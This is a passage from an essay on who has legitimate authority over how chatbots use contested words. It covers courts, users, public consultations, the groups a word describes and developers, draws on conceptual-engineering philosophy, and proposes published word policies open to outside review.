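Language models hold a great deal of information about usage, so they could still help a court. A researcher could use one to find and sort thousands of real sentences containing "landscaping" for the judge and both parties to check. Researchers can also survey people on whether they would apply the word to a trampoline. Both methods give the court evidence of what people write or answer, while a chatbot's one-line definition gives it only a conclusion.

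Courts have long used dictionaries in much the same way, and lawyers choose whichever dictionary suits them. But an old dictionary doesn't change, so both sides can read the entry years later. A developer may change a model before an appeal, and the losing side might then be unable to reproduce the answer that counted against it.

A judge's decision about what a word means can also change how people use it. Suppose a court relies on a model and rules that installing a trampoline is landscaping. Insurers rewrite their policies, lawyers quote the ruling, and developers train later models on both. When another judge puts the question to one of those models, there is more evidence for answering yes, partly because an earlier model gave that answer. The developer may have intended the model only to follow usage, but the court made it an authority on usage by relying on it.

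Courts have an advantage over the models they consult because a judge has to give reasons in public, a higher court can overturn the ruling, and a legislature can define the word for future cases. These checks don't work properly if the ruling depends on a model's answer that nobody can explain.

### Users, the public and the people a word describes

A user's claim is strongest over their own text. If a novelist wants "colour" or an activist wants "Latinx" in a letter, the model should write it, since they will sign the result. Features such as custom instructions let users state lasting preferences, but people don't write instructions against a habit they haven't noticed. Nearly all the players in the game with cups and mugs didn't notice the chatbot's habit.

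Individual settings also don't change what everyone else reads, so some developers have consulted the public about their models' rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting principles.

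The way the organisers counted votes matters for contested words. The participants fell into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the organisers looked for statements that both groups supported. In simplified form, if a share a of one group and a share b of the other agree with a statement, its score is

a × b

Suppose 90% of one group and 20% of the other want a model to use a particular definition of "woman", while 60% of each group want it to explain the rival definitions. The first proposal scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the second 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the second wins. But if the first group makes up four-fifths of the participants, 76% of participants overall support the first proposal, and it would easily win an ordinary vote.

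The choice of voting rule can determine in advance which policy the public appears to favour. A simple majority tends to favour having models follow existing usage, with the majority's usage as the standard, while a rule that requires support across groups tends to favour neutrality. Whoever organises the consultation picks the rule, and in practice that has been the developer. In 2025, OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of more than 1,000 people from several countries and adopted some of the changes they favoured, but it kept the final decision for itself.

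The people a word describes have a special claim that neither voting rule accounts for. Many autistic people prefer "autistic person", for example, while many professionals learned to say "person with autism". If a model followed the most common usage, a large number of teachers and doctors could outvote the people they were talking about. The people described have to live with the name, and using the one they prefer usually takes others very little effort.

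Members of a group don't always agree on what to be called, and the group's most visible representatives may not share the views of other members. For example, a developer that consulted only the campaigners for "Latinx" would have misjudged what most Hispanic Americans wanted to be called. It is better to ask a broad sample of the group, and to let individuals choose a different name for themselves.

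Self-naming also covers less than people sometimes say, because a description such as "non-violent" is a claim about what a group did, not just a name for it. The crowd that broke the bank's windows can choose what to call its movement. If it calls itself non-violent, the model can report that, but the bank's staff and the police have an equal interest in how others describe the event.

### When it is legitimate to spread a concept

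Sebastian Köhler and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2025 for separating the merit of a concept from the ethics of spreading it. This helps explain why the dispute over "woman" has two parts. Even if Jenkins's definition were the best available, a company wouldn't necessarily be entitled to quietly use it in millions of people's news summaries. A developer could also consult everyone, disclose everything and still end up with a poor definition.

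In *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, Queloz and Bieber (2022) question whether it should be easy to get people to adopt better concepts. Most philosophers treat the difficulty as a problem to solve, but Queloz and Bieber argue that the ambition to remove it conflicts with the idea of liberal democratic politics. If people can ignore a proposed concept, its supporters have to persuade them and can't impose it by decree.

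They make exceptions for areas where people need a shared terminology, such as some professions. Two air traffic controllers who use the same instruction in different senses could cause a collision, so it makes sense for an institution to fix the meaning and enforce it. The controllers accept this as part of the job and can still use the words however they like outside work. Discussing whether a protest was violent doesn't require that kind of coordination, because people with different concepts of violence can understand each other well enough once they say what happened.

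Queloz and Bieber also point out that people can regulate how much control anyone has over conceptual change. This applies directly to chat models, which make it easier for one organisation to spread a usage. A developer can give up some of this power without knowing which concept is best, for instance by having the model describe events before labelling them.

However, the difficulty of changing concepts also kept a narrow concept of rape, which excluded rape by a husband, in place for generations, and the delay harmed married women. Someone who wants concepts to be easier to change could say that a liberal society should have wanted that one to change faster. This is a serious objection to treating difficulty as good in itself, although the same difficulty also hinders powerful companies that want to spread a worse concept.

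Reformers also have to explain why anyone should accept their concept. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, calls this the authority problem. Greater precision or consistency is a good reason for people who already want those things, such as scientists building a theory. In other cases, Queloz argues, a reformer has to look at what people use the concept for. A developer could say that "violence" is more precise if it covers only harm to people. But a shopkeeper who uses the word to say that the street is no longer safe has no reason to care, because the new concept is less useful for saying that.

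Every claimant has interests besides finding the best concept, which the discussion so far has left out. In *Conceptual Domination*, Shields argues that people often press others to use a concept in a certain way to further interests unrelated to finding the right view of it, and that philosophers are too quick to assume otherwise. For example, one of the three goals at the start of OpenAI's Model Spec is to maintain the company's "license to operate". This gives the company a reason to avoid words that powerful officials dislike, whatever the words' merits.

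A claimant with an interest in the outcome may still be right. The Spanish academy benefits when companies adopt its spellings, but the spellings may also be good. It is fairer to check whether claimants apply the same standard when it is inconvenient. If US officials object to "systemic racism" because the term builds a political judgment into an answer, they should have the same concern about a model that uses "Department of War" without comment.

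The table sets out where each claimant has good grounds to fix a meaning, and which of its interests should make others cautious.

| Claimant | Where it can reasonably fix a meaning | Interest to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Terms in its own rules and product instructions | Avoiding complaints and keeping customers |
| Government | Its laws, forms and internal documents | Making its own position sound like the neutral one |
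| Language academy | Spelling in schools and official texts that already follow it | Remaining important as machines write more text |
| Court | The contract or statute in the case before it | Finding quick support for a result already reached |
| User | Text that the user will sign | Getting the model to confirm the user's side of a dispute |
| Group that a word describes | The name that others use for the group | Extending control of the name to judgments about its conduct |

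Limits on who can decide how a word is used matter most when two parties' claims conflict. A US federal agency can insist on "Gulf of America" in its own forms, but its authority doesn't extend to a Mexican student who asks a language model for help with geography homework. Many conflicts about words are easier to resolve once it is clear who will sign the text and who will read it.

That leaves general answers to the public. No claimant has the right to control these, but a developer still has to write them. The developer's best claim is that it decides on the public's behalf and lets others inspect its decisions. It could publish a dated list of the contested words it has given the model instructions about, with its reasons and an address for objections. Anthropic already publishes many of its prompts, and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec along with some of the tests it uses to check compliance.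 An entry for "violence" would let outsiders compare the model's answers with what the company had decided.

Publication alone would still leave the company judging objections to its own decisions. It could commit to answering objections publicly with reasons, as courts do, or let an independent panel require it to reconsider an entry. The panel would need members who disagree about the words in question. Otherwise it would have the same weakness as Swift's proposed society, in which a few well-qualified people were to settle the language for everyone.
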